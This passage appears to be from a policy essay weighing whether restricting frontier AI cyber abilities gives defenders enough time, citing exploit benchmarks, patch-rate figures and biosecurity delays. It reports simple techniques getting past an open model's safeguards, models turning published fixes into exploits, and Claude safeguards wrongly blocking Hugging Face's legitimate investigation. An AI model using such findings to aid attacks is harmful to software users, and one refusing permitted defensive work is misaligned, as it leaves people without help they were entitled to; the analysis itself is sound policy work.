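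On one test, GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 came out in August, between four and five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for having this kind of ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so independent results matter.

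Those results are mixed. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes tests by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of attack tasks on simulated company networks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%. But The Decoder reports that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested it. Its safeguards did not block offensive work. Whether open models have caught up therefore depends on the test, so estimates of how long a restriction lasts are uncertain too.

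A compute threshold and Fable 5's blocks protect little once an open model has the restricted ability. Filtering virology out of a model's training data likewise protects nobody if an equally capable model with that knowledge is free to download. In each case, how long the line holds depends on the least careful developer near the frontier.

### Whether a few months are enough for repairs

A common reply is that the line doesn't have to last long, because a head start of a few months gives defenders enough time to make repairs. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start with Mythos Preview.

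Flaws still have to be patched after they are found. After ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 exploitable flaws from OpenAI's October search of Linux. At that rate, patching them all would take about five months, which is most or all of the lag that AISI measured. This estimate is crude, because repairs may speed up once maintainers have sorted through the reports. It also leaves out the time people take to install the patches.

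Installing a fix can take much longer than writing it. *php2shell*, from the security company Hacktron, discusses two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 69% of websites whose server-side language can be identified. A researcher found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol and worked with PHP's maintainers to fix them before the public announcement in October. Some systems will still be vulnerable for months or years because their owners rely on old software, can't tolerate downtime or lack staff.

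Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a security fix before the update that contains it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and it turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. OpenAI had expected less capable models to do this kind of work within a few years. For a flaw with a newly published fix, the useful warning time is therefore the time until users install it, however far behind the open models are.

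Hacktron found many attempts to exploit the PHP flaws but no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation by 26 October. It suggests two possible reasons, that stolen data is hard to turn into money and that open models are not yet good enough. To test the second explanation, it gave several models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to another website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 could not break into the remote site after more than 20 hours, and two other open models failed at the first step. This was one task set by one company, but the results suggest that defenders may have more time than benchmark scores imply.

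In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) calls the strain on emergency security teams that month a sign of "the system working", because more people and money were going into repairs. He expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders will need a new head start with each restricted model.

Defenders also gain when the interval ends. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that open-weight models help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. CBS News reports that Hugging Face had used an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its own servers because the safeguards on closed Claude models wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack. But the benefit goes mainly to organisations that can act on it. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who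 points out that, unlike a ransomware gang, a hospital cannot change tactics in a week.

The argument for a short head start is weaker in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so its figures don't show how long a restriction on biological help would last. CSIS recommends disease surveillance, vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly, and wider screening of DNA orders, all of which take time to build. By August 2026, the delay to the US screening update alone was three times the average lag that Edwards and Emberson measured.
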